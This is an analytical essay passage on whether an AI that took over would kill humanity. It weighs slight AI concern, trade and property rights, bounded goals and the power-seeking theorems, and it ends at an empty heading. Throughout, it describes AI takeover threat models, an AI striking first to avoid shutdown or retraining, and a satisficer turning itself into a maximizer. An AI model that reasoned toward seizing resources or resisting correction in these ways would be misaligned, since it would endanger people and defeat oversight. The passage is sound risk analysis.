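He puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects around 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percent to expected deaths, for a total of half of everyone alive. By extinction he means that a takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. He counts uploading as death if the person would not accept it on reflection.

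The result depends most on the estimated 85 percent chance that AI systems would care at least a little. One reader of the notes for Redwood Research agreed with the flow of the argument but put the chance that AI systems would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If 15 percent replaces 85 and nothing else changes, the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough falls from about 70 percent to 12. Greenblatt ran out of time to defend the 85 percent in detail, so it has the least support of his estimates.

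Christiano gives a similar but less detailed estimate. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of involving billions of deaths. He considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause, since a few days' head start can be decisive in a war even if it hardly changes the total resources available. The next most likely causes, in his view, are weak systems that kill people during a takeover and systems with a goal that people's survival would get in the way of, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He considers all of these more likely than the case Soares describes, in which a system kills people for resources because it doesn't care at all.

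Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt offers this argument as reassurance. Christiano says the probability of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent, and Greenblatt says moderate disagreements about the figures probably shouldn't change what people do.

### Why a system might care slightly

An AI might care slightly about humans for several reasons. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that learning from an enormous amount of human writing, or a partly successful attempt to give AI systems good values, could leave them feeling about humanity as people would about a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which people would be unwilling to let die out if saving it took trivial resources and was completely safe. Christiano adds that humans would have created the system and dealt with it from the start, and he sees plenty of ways for a mind to end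 up caring a little about beings like that. The system might also spare humans because of other civilizations. It could expect to meet aliens one day who would pay for living humans, or suspect that it was inside a simulation run to see how it treated the weak. Some writers go further and argue that agents who can never meet or communicate may still have reason to do each other favours, an idea known as *acausal trade*. Greenblatt notes that only a tiny fraction of such agents would need to care about human survival, provided that the AI took this reasoning seriously. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but he told Christiano that one prominent version of the acausal argument had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

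### Whether slight concern would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care slightly about people without using even a small share of its resources for them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their book, they distinguish an AI with some humanlike values from one that gives all of our values a low weight and will act on them once it has satisfied the rest. An AI with some humanlike values will steer towards whatever outcome it ranks highest overall, and that outcome may not include people.

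The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85 percent gives an example in which slight concern would supposedly be enough, but the example shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 and using a star for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Killing all eight billion people would then be as bad, to the AI, as losing 8 million stars. The reader infers that the AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, because the reachable universe is worth vastly more than 8 million stars.

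Ord's figures support the opposite conclusion. At the rate at which galaxies pass out of reach, the AI would lose 8 million stars, the value it places on everyone alive, in about twenty minutes. It would lose at least 17 billion stars by waiting a month, so it would kill everyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about agents that care somewhat leads to the same conclusion, because Δ, the most that anything done to people could matter to the AI, is 8 billion, while the gain from not waiting is at least 17 trillion. To accept a month's delay, the AI would have to value each person at more than two stars, or at more than two hundred if the larger estimate of the number of stars is right.

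Whether slight concern is enough thus depends on how it changes as the AI gains resources. Christiano measures concern as a share of resources, so the amount devoted to it grows with the total. The concern in the reader's example has a fixed size, so the prospect of billions of galaxies outweighs it. People's concerns often behave more like shares, because their other wants become less pressing once they have plenty. Yudkowsky suspects that an AI would always have at least one want that more energy could help satisfy.

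Another worry is that the AI would keep something, but not us. Soares has said he expects it to keep an improved imitation, and he compares this to human conservation. People who decided to preserve the environment might well change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. The page at If Anyone Builds It adds that conservationists with enough power would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat their hosts alive. An AI that liked having people around might change people in similar ways.

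Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways an AI could misread a wish for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

Christiano thinks this misrepresents how helping works. In a separate exchange with Soares, he said that most people who tried to help weaker creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. Respecting what others want usually includes leaving them some say in their own affairs, and he doesn't think it takes a perfect theory of human wishes to avoid killing everyone. Soares was more worried about creatures that agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at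 the start. But the conversation moved him somewhat towards expecting that an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. By then the two were arguing about how much an AI could change people before the result stopped counting as survival, rather than about energy or galaxies.

Greenblatt acknowledges that his argument could fail because very small priorities tend not to get done. People and organizations almost never do a good job of tasks that need very few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work, because every task takes some attention and organizing. An AI might sincerely prefer that people live but never arrange it. He considers this plausible but unlikely, and suggests that a system in charge of a massive industrial expansion may be better able to handle such details than we are.

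Humanity's prominence also makes it more likely to be spared. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the essay's author argues that humanity as a whole stands out enough that an AI would consider using the few resources needed to spare it. It's hard to see how a system could take over a planet without noticing the people who had been running it. Being noticed doesn't guarantee protection, though, since biologists found the Kihansi spray toad three years before the dam's operators began to divert the river.

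Soares relies most on his claim that getting an AI to care about people at all is nearly as hard as getting its goals right. Greenblatt's doubtful reader infers that engineers who knew how to make an AI care about actual humans could probably have prevented the takeover, so if a takeover has happened, they probably didn't know how.

Christiano replies that kindness can arise without anyone aiming for it, as it did when humans evolved. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want. He doesn't see why an AI should be a million times less kind, especially when it is trained to imitate kind people and rewarded for behaving kindly. Humans are only one example, and he accepts that arguments about how unusual they are could lower the chance of such kindness in an AI to 50 percent or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero.

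Christiano did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, which might remove kindness that evolution would have left in place. He thinks this argument works only if kindness puts the AI at a disadvantage in training. He agrees that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability.

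## The case that trade and property would limit conversion

Christiano and Greenblatt's argument fails if an AI system doesn't care about people at all, but some economists and lawyers have an argument that could still apply. They point out that strangers in a city feel no great affection for each other but mostly leave each other's belongings alone, because they gain more from dealing with each other than from robbery, and because the law protects them all.

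Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009 on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. Most, he argued, would want a place where people valued their skills, goods were cheap and theft was rare. Few would look for a nation of short, stupid, sickly people or consult surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks we should judge future robots the same way. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, he says, the choice becomes more like picking a country to retire to. People would have few skills to sell, so they would mainly need neighbours law-abiding enough to respect their savings. In a very rich universe, he expects those savings to buy a "comfortable if not central" place.

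### Why fighting might not pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, develop the argument in more detail. They think current law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. A company owns the AI system it builds, and can switch it off or retrain it if its goals turn out wrong. A capable system with such goals therefore has a reason to strike first, and people who realise this have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with made-up payoffs:

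| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A treaty not to fight would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish a side that broke it and won. Salib and Goldstein propose smaller agreements instead. They would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, which companies already have. A system might then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from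 a surprise attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, but war is also stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help each side trust that the other meant to keep the peace.

Some evidence that trade discourages violence comes from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less violence between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But nobody in these cases could replace the people on the other side with cheap machines.

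The model also makes peace look more attractive than it should. It leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if the agent is fairly patient. An agent that valued each exchange 0.1 percent less than the one before would never gain more than 3,000 from trade. A bigger problem is that an attack in the model yields a single prize, while trade yields gains forever. A system that seized the world's mines and power stations could keep using them. It would have to compare what it could produce with people's resources against what people could give it if they kept those resources.

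### Hot dogs, buns and land

Defenders of trade often appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries, although he doesn't think the principle protects us. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and another 10 to make 15 buns. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50.

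Sylvania is worse at both jobs, but its disadvantage is smaller for hot dogs. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one of its own. Both therefore gain if a hot dog trades for 2 buns. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and sells 15 of them for 30 buns. Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, and both end up with everything they wanted.

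The textbook example leaves out what Sylvanians need to stay alive and the land they live on. Suppose they need all 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to survive and can't work more than 50 hours. If they work as long as they can and hand over everything they don't need, Freedonia receives 20 hot dogs and its own work falls by 4 hours, to 22. Sylvania's workers can't save it more than that. If Freedonia could save 6 hours by using Sylvania's land itself, it would save more time that way than through trade.

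| What Freedonia does | Hours it has to work |
|---|---|
| Makes everything itself | 26 |
| Trades at 2 buns per hot dog | 25 |
| Trades, and takes everything the Sylvanians can spare | 22 |
| Takes the land without a fight | 20 |
| Takes the land in a war that uses up 3 hours of work | 23 |

If Freedonia can take the land without a fight, nothing the Sylvanians can make will persuade it to let them stay. If taking the land requires a war that uses up 3 hours, the Sylvanians can keep it, but only by giving up most of what they have to spare. Ordinary trade would not be enough, because Freedonia would work 25 hours if it traded and only 23 if it went to war.

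Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. If the Sylvanians are going to be there anyway, Freedonia should trade with them, but it doesn't follow that Freedonia is better off with them there.

### What happened to working horses

American farm horses are a test of what happens when a worker's upkeep exceeds the value of its work. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of farm mechanization, estimates that feeding horses and mules took about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, an area about the size of Japan. Between 1880 and 1920, farm work animals ate the crops from roughly 22 percent of harvested cropland.

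The number of horses on American farms fell from a peak of 21.4 million in 1915 to 10.8 million by the start of 1939, according to *1938* (2013), a blog post of farm statistics. The average price of a horse also fell, from $105.85 in 1910–14 to $84.40. Lower prices did not stop the decline, because buyers still had to feed the horses. Census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026) show that farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered horses and mules. *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* puts the combined number of horses and mules at over 25 million in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960.

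The decline continued until the 1970s, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, and a slow recovery followed. By 2002 there were 3.7 million horses and related animals on farms. The real recovery may have been larger, because the farm census leaves out horses kept elsewhere. An undated estimate of 10.31 million horses can't be compared directly with the earlier counts because it isn't limited to farms. Farmer Mac's *“Pasture” Prime?* (2025), a farm lender's analysis, notes that people now keep horses for pleasure as well as for work.

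Horses probably still had a comparative advantage in the jobs they were relatively less bad at, but their work wasn't worth the cost of their feed. Their partial recovery is due in large part to people who like horses, which supports Christiano's argument about slight concern more than an argument about trade. Unlike horses, people own land, and whether that would protect them is a separate question from whether anyone would want their labour.

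### What human work could be worth

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in labour could break down, depending on what AI systems are short of. If a system is short of energy, people are a burden because they need energy to live, and it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of computer chips, people may still be useful, because nobody needs specialised chips to survive. They give the example of a system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own computers better than people can, but any computing time it spent steering repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. So it might hire people to do the repairs and pay them with vaccine formulas. Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable system might build fusion reactors, which would end an energy shortage and leave chips as the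 limit.

Land could also be a limit. By Kleidon's estimates, feeding one person takes about 1,000 watts of plant growth, which requires roughly 1,000 square metres. Solar panels on the same ground would supply about 33 kilowatts of electricity. A system with no other use for people would benefit from feeding them only if their work were worth more than that electricity, after subtracting what the panels took to build. This trade-off hardly matters while deserts have room for panels, but it would matter a great deal if the system had already filled them.

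In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He finds that wages approach what the computing needed to replace a worker could earn in its best other use. Suppose a chip could do a repair in an hour, or earn $100 in that hour doing something else. A person could then charge up to $100 for the repair, because above that price the chip's owner would use the chip for the repair instead.

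Salib and Goldstein think human work could become more valuable as AI systems improve, because each hour of computing would be worth more. But better systems may need less computing for each job. If new software could direct the repair in a thousandth of an hour, the most a person could charge would fall to ten cents, unless an hour on the chip had become more valuable. That hour would have to be worth a thousand times more to prevent any fall.

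In Restrepo's model, wages need not fall to zero even though labour's share of total income eventually does. If people and computers each produce 1 unit, people account for half of all output. If computers later produce 99 units while people still produce 1, people's share falls to 1 percent, although they produce as much as before. Restrepo also thinks people might keep much of today's work. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a lot of it "may not be essential for future growth", so it may never be worth using computers to do it.

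But a steady wage is not enough if food and land become too expensive. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that machines able to replace people at every task could drive wages below what a person needs to survive. He acknowledges that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. But earlier machines left plenty of work that only people could do, while horses had no such work to fall back on.

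People who doubt that AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replies that we would if we could talk to them. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, less than human cleaners cost. Ants could also clear pipes or guard crops, but we can't explain the job to them or tell them that we would pay. The comparison is misleading because AI systems can talk to us. Grace concedes, however, that ants can do many things we can't, whereas people may eventually have no such skills to offer AI. Even then, people and AI could agree that people would keep out of the way. She suggests that even offering ants a plate of honey to leave the house would benefit both sides.

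### Settling under threat

A deal of this kind can work even if no one needs human labour. It requires only that war would destroy resources the two sides could otherwise divide. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

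The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger. If the AI would win with probability *p* and the war would destroy a share *c* of everything, the AI expects to end up with

p × (1 − c).

It will refuse any settlement that offers less, so people can keep at most 1 − p(1 − c). The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | People's expected share if they fight | Most they could keep in a settlement |
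|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In every row, both sides do better by settling, but a settlement with a stronger AI can leave people with very little. How much this matters depends on how much there is to divide. Feeding everyone takes roughly a twentieth of all the plant growth on land. If the AI could reach only Earth and people kept 2 percent of that growth, it would feed only about 40 percent of them. If the AI already controlled most of the Sun's output, even 0.2 percent of that output would be far more than people needed. People would therefore be worst off settling with an AI that was already very strong but still confined to Earth.

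People could improve their position by threatening to destroy things the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein mention retreating armies that burned their crops, and suggest a system that would automatically destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover. Such a system might protect people, but it would do so by putting much of the planet at risk.

It's also hard to see how a settlement would last. An AI that agreed to take 40 percent when the sides were evenly matched could demand 98 percent once it was almost sure to win. People who expected this might attack while they still had a chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the rivalry between Athens and Sparta, in which fear of a rising power helped start a war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* therefore opposes giving AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies theories of war to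 AI, argues that broken commitments and mistakes about the AI's capabilities are especially likely causes of such a conflict.

### Property and the fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues that people could keep their property even if their labour became worthless and they had no power to fight. He gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to seize it, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they don't seize it partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. People would stop investing if they thought their own state might be next. AI systems that owned property and traded with one another would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

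Assadi's argument depends on there being many AI systems, none of which could win alone, because a single dominant system would have no equal to fear. He concedes that the argument would also fail if AI systems could coordinate well enough to seize human property and still trust one another, or if they settled on a rule that only AIs could own things. He thinks a gradual transition, with people and AI systems working together in the same organisations, would make these outcomes less likely. He estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI systems will improve their own software so fast that there is no such transition.

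The history of the Cherokees is a difficult case for Assadi. They had treaties with the federal government, and officials encouraged them to farm more intensively under a policy that Thomas Jefferson favoured. Jefferson expected that they would then need less land and could give up the rest without harm. Assadi says the policy worked well with the Cherokees. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Andrew Jackson's administration nevertheless pursued their removal, and the Cherokees lost their land and had to move to what is now Oklahoma.

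Assadi blames the loss of Cherokee land on racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep white settlers out. He argues that breaking the agreements was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars with them grew worse. That may be true for the country as a whole, but the settlers who got the land gained from it, while soldiers and other settlers on the frontier bore much of the harm. An AI system could similarly gain from taking someone's land while every other system shared the loss of trust.

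The removal also did not stop white Americans from trusting one another's property rights, including their titles to former Cherokee land. The line between citizens and Native Americans was clear enough that most citizens had little reason to think they would be next. Alaskans are safer because they are fellow citizens of everyone who might rob them. Assadi says that most natural ways of dividing the world into groups do not lead to war, and he thinks giving AI systems rights would make a division between humans and AIs less likely. But the Cherokees had recognised rights, which a court upheld, and they still lost their land because the people with the power to enforce those rights no longer wanted to.

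Property would also protect nature less reliably than it would protect people. A landowner could sell a forest to an AI system that wanted to put solar panels there, and the animals would have no say. Hanson remarks that wild animals don't obey the law and are hard to form productive relations with. AI systems could respect everyone's property rights and still convert much of the planet by buying it.

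Hanson hopes that AI systems would keep peace with human retirees through the same law they use among themselves. This would work only while the most powerful systems still needed that law and found it too risky to exclude people from it. Salib and Goldstein think legislation could help both sides settle on such rules early, while people still have something to offer. They don't claim that legislation could restrain systems that no longer gained anything by obeying it.

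## The case that many agents would want only a limited amount

A system that gained nothing from people or their laws might still leave Earth alone if it had no use for the planet's resources. Some of Yudkowsky's critics expect each AI system to take only the few gigawatts it needs and then stop, which would not require it to care about people.

### When an agent stops

Economists hold that an agent should stop acquiring something when the next unit costs more than it is worth to the agent. A farmer keeps spreading fertiliser until another sack costs more than the extra grain is worth. The value of the next unit is called its *marginal value*, and for most things people want, it falls as they get more.

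Suppose an agent scores outcomes from 0 to 1 by the formula

U = 1 − exp(−R/R₀),

where R is the amount of resources it has and R₀ sets the scale of its wants. The first R₀ brings its score to 0.63, the second to 0.86 and the fifth to just over 0.99. The marginal value is

dU/dR = (1/R₀) × exp(−R/R₀),

which shrinks by a factor of 2.7 with each further R₀. When the agent has 50 R₀, another unit adds about 10²² times less than the first unit did.

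The marginal value never reaches zero, so this agent would still take another galaxy if doing so had no downside. But even a tiny downside makes it stop quite early. If the downside of each further R₀ is *c*, measured on the same scale as the agent's score, the agent stops at R₀ × ln(1/c).

| Cost of each further R₀, as a share of the best possible score | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 R₀ |
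| 1 in a million | 14 R₀ |
| 1 in a trillion | 28 R₀ |
| 1 in 10²² | 51 R₀ |
| Nothing | It never stops |

Effort, risk or a slight reluctance to harm something could be enough to stop the agent from taking more. Once it has 50 R₀, the rest of the universe could add only 2 × 10⁻²² to its score, so any preference for sparing Earth that counts for more than that would lead it to do so. An AI that gives people's lives a fixed value would kill everyone to avoid a month's delay if it valued each of billions of stars equally, but not if it had nearly everything it wanted before it reached them.

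How much an agent would gain from more resources depends largely on the shape of its goal. Suppose an agent has an R₀ of 20 terawatts, roughly what humanity uses now, and already has all the Sun's output except the part that falls on Earth. The table compares how much Earth's sunlight would add under four kinds of goal. All four give the first 20 terawatts a value between about 0.6 and 1, so the results are roughly comparable.

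| Goal | Value of R | What Earth's sunlight would add |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | R/R₀ | 8,500 |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + R/R₀) | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Levelling off | 1 − exp(−R/R₀) | A decimal point followed by about 8 trillion zeros |
| True plateau | R/R₀ up to 1, then always 1 | 0 |

An agent with a linear goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, values the last ton of steel as much as the first. A logarithmic goal has no upper limit either, but the agent has to double its resources to get the same gain again. If the goal instead stops benefiting from more resources past some point, an agent that has reached that point is indifferent to taking Earth's sunlight, and any disadvantage to taking it would be enough to stop the agent.

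These results also depend on R₀ being small compared with what the agent already has. If R₀ were the output of a whole galaxy, the curve would be almost straight over any amount the Solar System could supply, and the agent would treat Earth much as a linear agent would. An agent still confined to Earth could do great damage before it had enough. If solar panels yield 33 watts per square metre, an agent with an R₀ of 20 terawatts would need 8.5 million square kilometres of them to reach 14 R₀, an area a little smaller than the Sahara. To reach 50 R₀, it would need to cover a fifth of the world's land. An agent with an R₀ of one gigawatt could reach 50 R₀ with panels covering an area the size of Greater London.

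Diminishing returns also make an agent more cautious. Suppose the agent whose goal levels off is sure of keeping 4.6 R₀, which gives it a score of 0.99. If a successful takeover would give it everything and a failed one would leave it with nothing, the agent would attempt one only if the chance of success were above 99 percent. A linear agent with the same holdings would give them up for a one-in-a-trillion chance at the Sun's whole output.

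### Why an agent might keep going anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some wants can be fully satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page that accompanies their book, they give the example of a diver who will fight for air when the equipment fails but doesn't hoard oxygen at home. The same diver may also want to make the world better, which has no obvious limit. A person with both wants is never fully satisfied, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI with even one unlimited want.

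That is mathematically correct, and the unlimited want can be very weak. Suppose an agent's wants all level off at around 20 terawatts except one, which is linear and counts for a trillionth as much at the start. Capturing all of Earth's sunlight would then add about 10⁻⁸ of what the limited wants are worth together, and a modest concern for life on Earth would outweigh that. But a month's delay puts at least 17 billion stars out of reach. Even if those stars averaged a tenth of the Sun's output, the agent would lose 30 billion times as much through the weak want alone as all its limited wants together are worth. So a single weak want could determine what happens to people, provided that it extends to distant galaxies and the system can reach them.

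An agent that wants only a limited amount might still keep acquiring resources as insurance. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one car red. It could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defences so nobody could ever paint it blue. More defences would always be useful, because aliens might arrive in millions of years.

How much this matters depends on how quickly extra resources reduce the agent's risk. If each power station has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others, a second station cuts the chance that all of them fail to one in a hundred, and 22 stations cut it to one in 10²². Extra resources may reduce the danger from an attack more slowly, because an attack could destroy every station at once. Suppose an agent with 20 terawatts is certain to be defeated, and each doubling of its resources halves that danger.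 Going from 40 terawatts to 80 would then cut the danger from a half to a quarter, which is well worth fighting for. But if the agent already had the rest of the Sun's output, adding Earth's sunlight would reduce the danger by only about 2 × 10⁻²³. Insurance would still give a completely indifferent agent a reason to keep taking more, but by then a slight preference for sparing Earth would outweigh that reason.

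Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that needed only a few solar systems would still start with Earth's resources. It could meet its goals without killing anyone, but might not bother to if it didn't care about people.

Another idea is to build a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough. But many plans may be good enough. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, where agents burn cells to turn 0s into 1s, an agent that needs only two 1s can equally well burn two of its own four cells or two of the people's. If it needs three 1s, it has to take at least two cells from the people.

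Yudkowsky makes a related objection in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, and one such plan is to build a maximizer, a system that pursues the goal as far as possible. That may even be the easiest plan, just as a very lazy person might do best to summon a hard-working genie. The satisficer could also rewrite its own code to become a maximizer. The objection doesn't show that a satisficer would do either, since it could also do the job itself. But people would be relying on a powerful system to happen to choose a harmless plan.

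Yudkowsky also doubts that developers would settle for easygoing systems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. AI companies say they hope to cure cancer and ageing, and he doesn't think a system that gives up easily could do either. So even if many AI systems wanted very little, people would still have to worry about the ones that developers built afterwards.

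Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, agreed in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book that one unlimited want would give an AI some reason to take over. But he argued that the AI might not try, because it might be fairly content with what it could get peacefully, dislike the methods a takeover required, or fear the consequences of failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the AI is so dominant that taking over would have practically no downside for it.

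He also questions whether an AI would want so many things. It might care about only one, such as a distorted version of the reward it received in training. Although companies will pay for systems that plan years ahead, he sees no clear commercial reason to build one that cares about every galaxy for the rest of time. This greatly affects the calculation above, because an AI that cared only about the next ten years would lose nothing when a distant galaxy passed out of reach.

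Carlsmith's reply works best for AI systems of middling ability, which know that a takeover attempt could fail. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down power. A system that had already taken over would no longer risk failure, so its choice would again depend on whether its wants outweighed any concern it had for Earth.

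### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to use proofs to determine whether most agents would seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in simplified worlds with a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

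"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever, much as it would be if switched off, can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one and can expect 2/3, so having a choice gives it more power.

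Their main proofs work by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. Across all possible shuffles, shutdown gets the highest reward only a tenth of the time. In the rest, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single end state and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

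The result concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and does not specify any amount of resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would mean taking it from others. Their agents always find the best policy. They admit that real systems rarely do, but expect the main conclusions to apply more widely.

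The theorem is also weaker for easily satisfied agents. If five of the ten states tie for the highest reward, shutdown is among the best in half the shuffles instead of a tenth. Such an agent could still avoid shutdown without losing anything, but in half the cases it would have no reason to resist.

### Some power or all of it

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often conflate three claims. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would seek it, and the third and strongest is that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad is glad to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Far fewer people would want to rule the world. He thinks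 the case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and that the theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't establish it.

Thorstad uses an invented place called Dreamland to show what is odd about counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either people could make AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's many states are all much alike. In the second case, we can predict little about what an agent will do from the number of states it can reach.

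Thorstad also objects to treating every shuffle of an agent's values as a serious possibility. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more shuffles in which he prefers a crime. These shuffles don't make him any more likely to have been a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. AI developers don't choose goals at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they warn that this may be hard.

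This seems a sound objection to inferring what real AI systems will do from what most possible goals would favour, but it doesn't show that training will produce good goals. Thorstad grants that some misalignment would be unsurprising, such as a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. For a catastrophe, he says, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or have a goal it could achieve on a scale large enough to outweigh that concern. But the size of the original mistake may matter less than whether the goal has a limit. If the system valued every extra cup equally, a small error in how much it valued each cup would add up to a large one once it could supply tea on a galactic scale.

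Gallow shows in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent with randomly picked desires tends to prefer options that leave less to chance only when it has more than two options. With two, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. With more, a sure thing is more likely to be the best option because a gamble averages good and bad outcomes together, while a single outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad for the agent. The effect can be small. If one option guarantees one outcome, each of two others is an even gamble between two outcomes, and the values the agent places on outcomes follow a bell curve, the agent picks the sure thing about 37 percent of the time and each gamble about 32 percent.

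Gallow also finds that agents lean towards choices that leave them more choices later, which lends some support to the claim that agents keep their options open. But he finds no lean towards gathering resources, so his results don't support the claim that agents would gather everything within reach. Thorstad reports that Gallow also suggests disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

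Tarsney's proof that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals also shows why satiation matters. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two positions. In one, it can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to a quarter, with the other nine equally likely. The table shows each agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

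| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes nine of the ten | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: likes one of the ten | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent picks the first position and the hard-to-please agent picks the second. An agent with limited wants is likely to be easy to please, and would mainly want protection against a few bad outcomes. That gives it a reason to seek some resources, but perhaps not many.

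Tarsney thinks almost any agent would be tempted by near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain, and this part of his analysis applies to seeking everything. But he makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without such power, and for cases where seeking it has serious downsides. An agent near its plateau fits the first exception. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept whatever the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

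### What trained models have done

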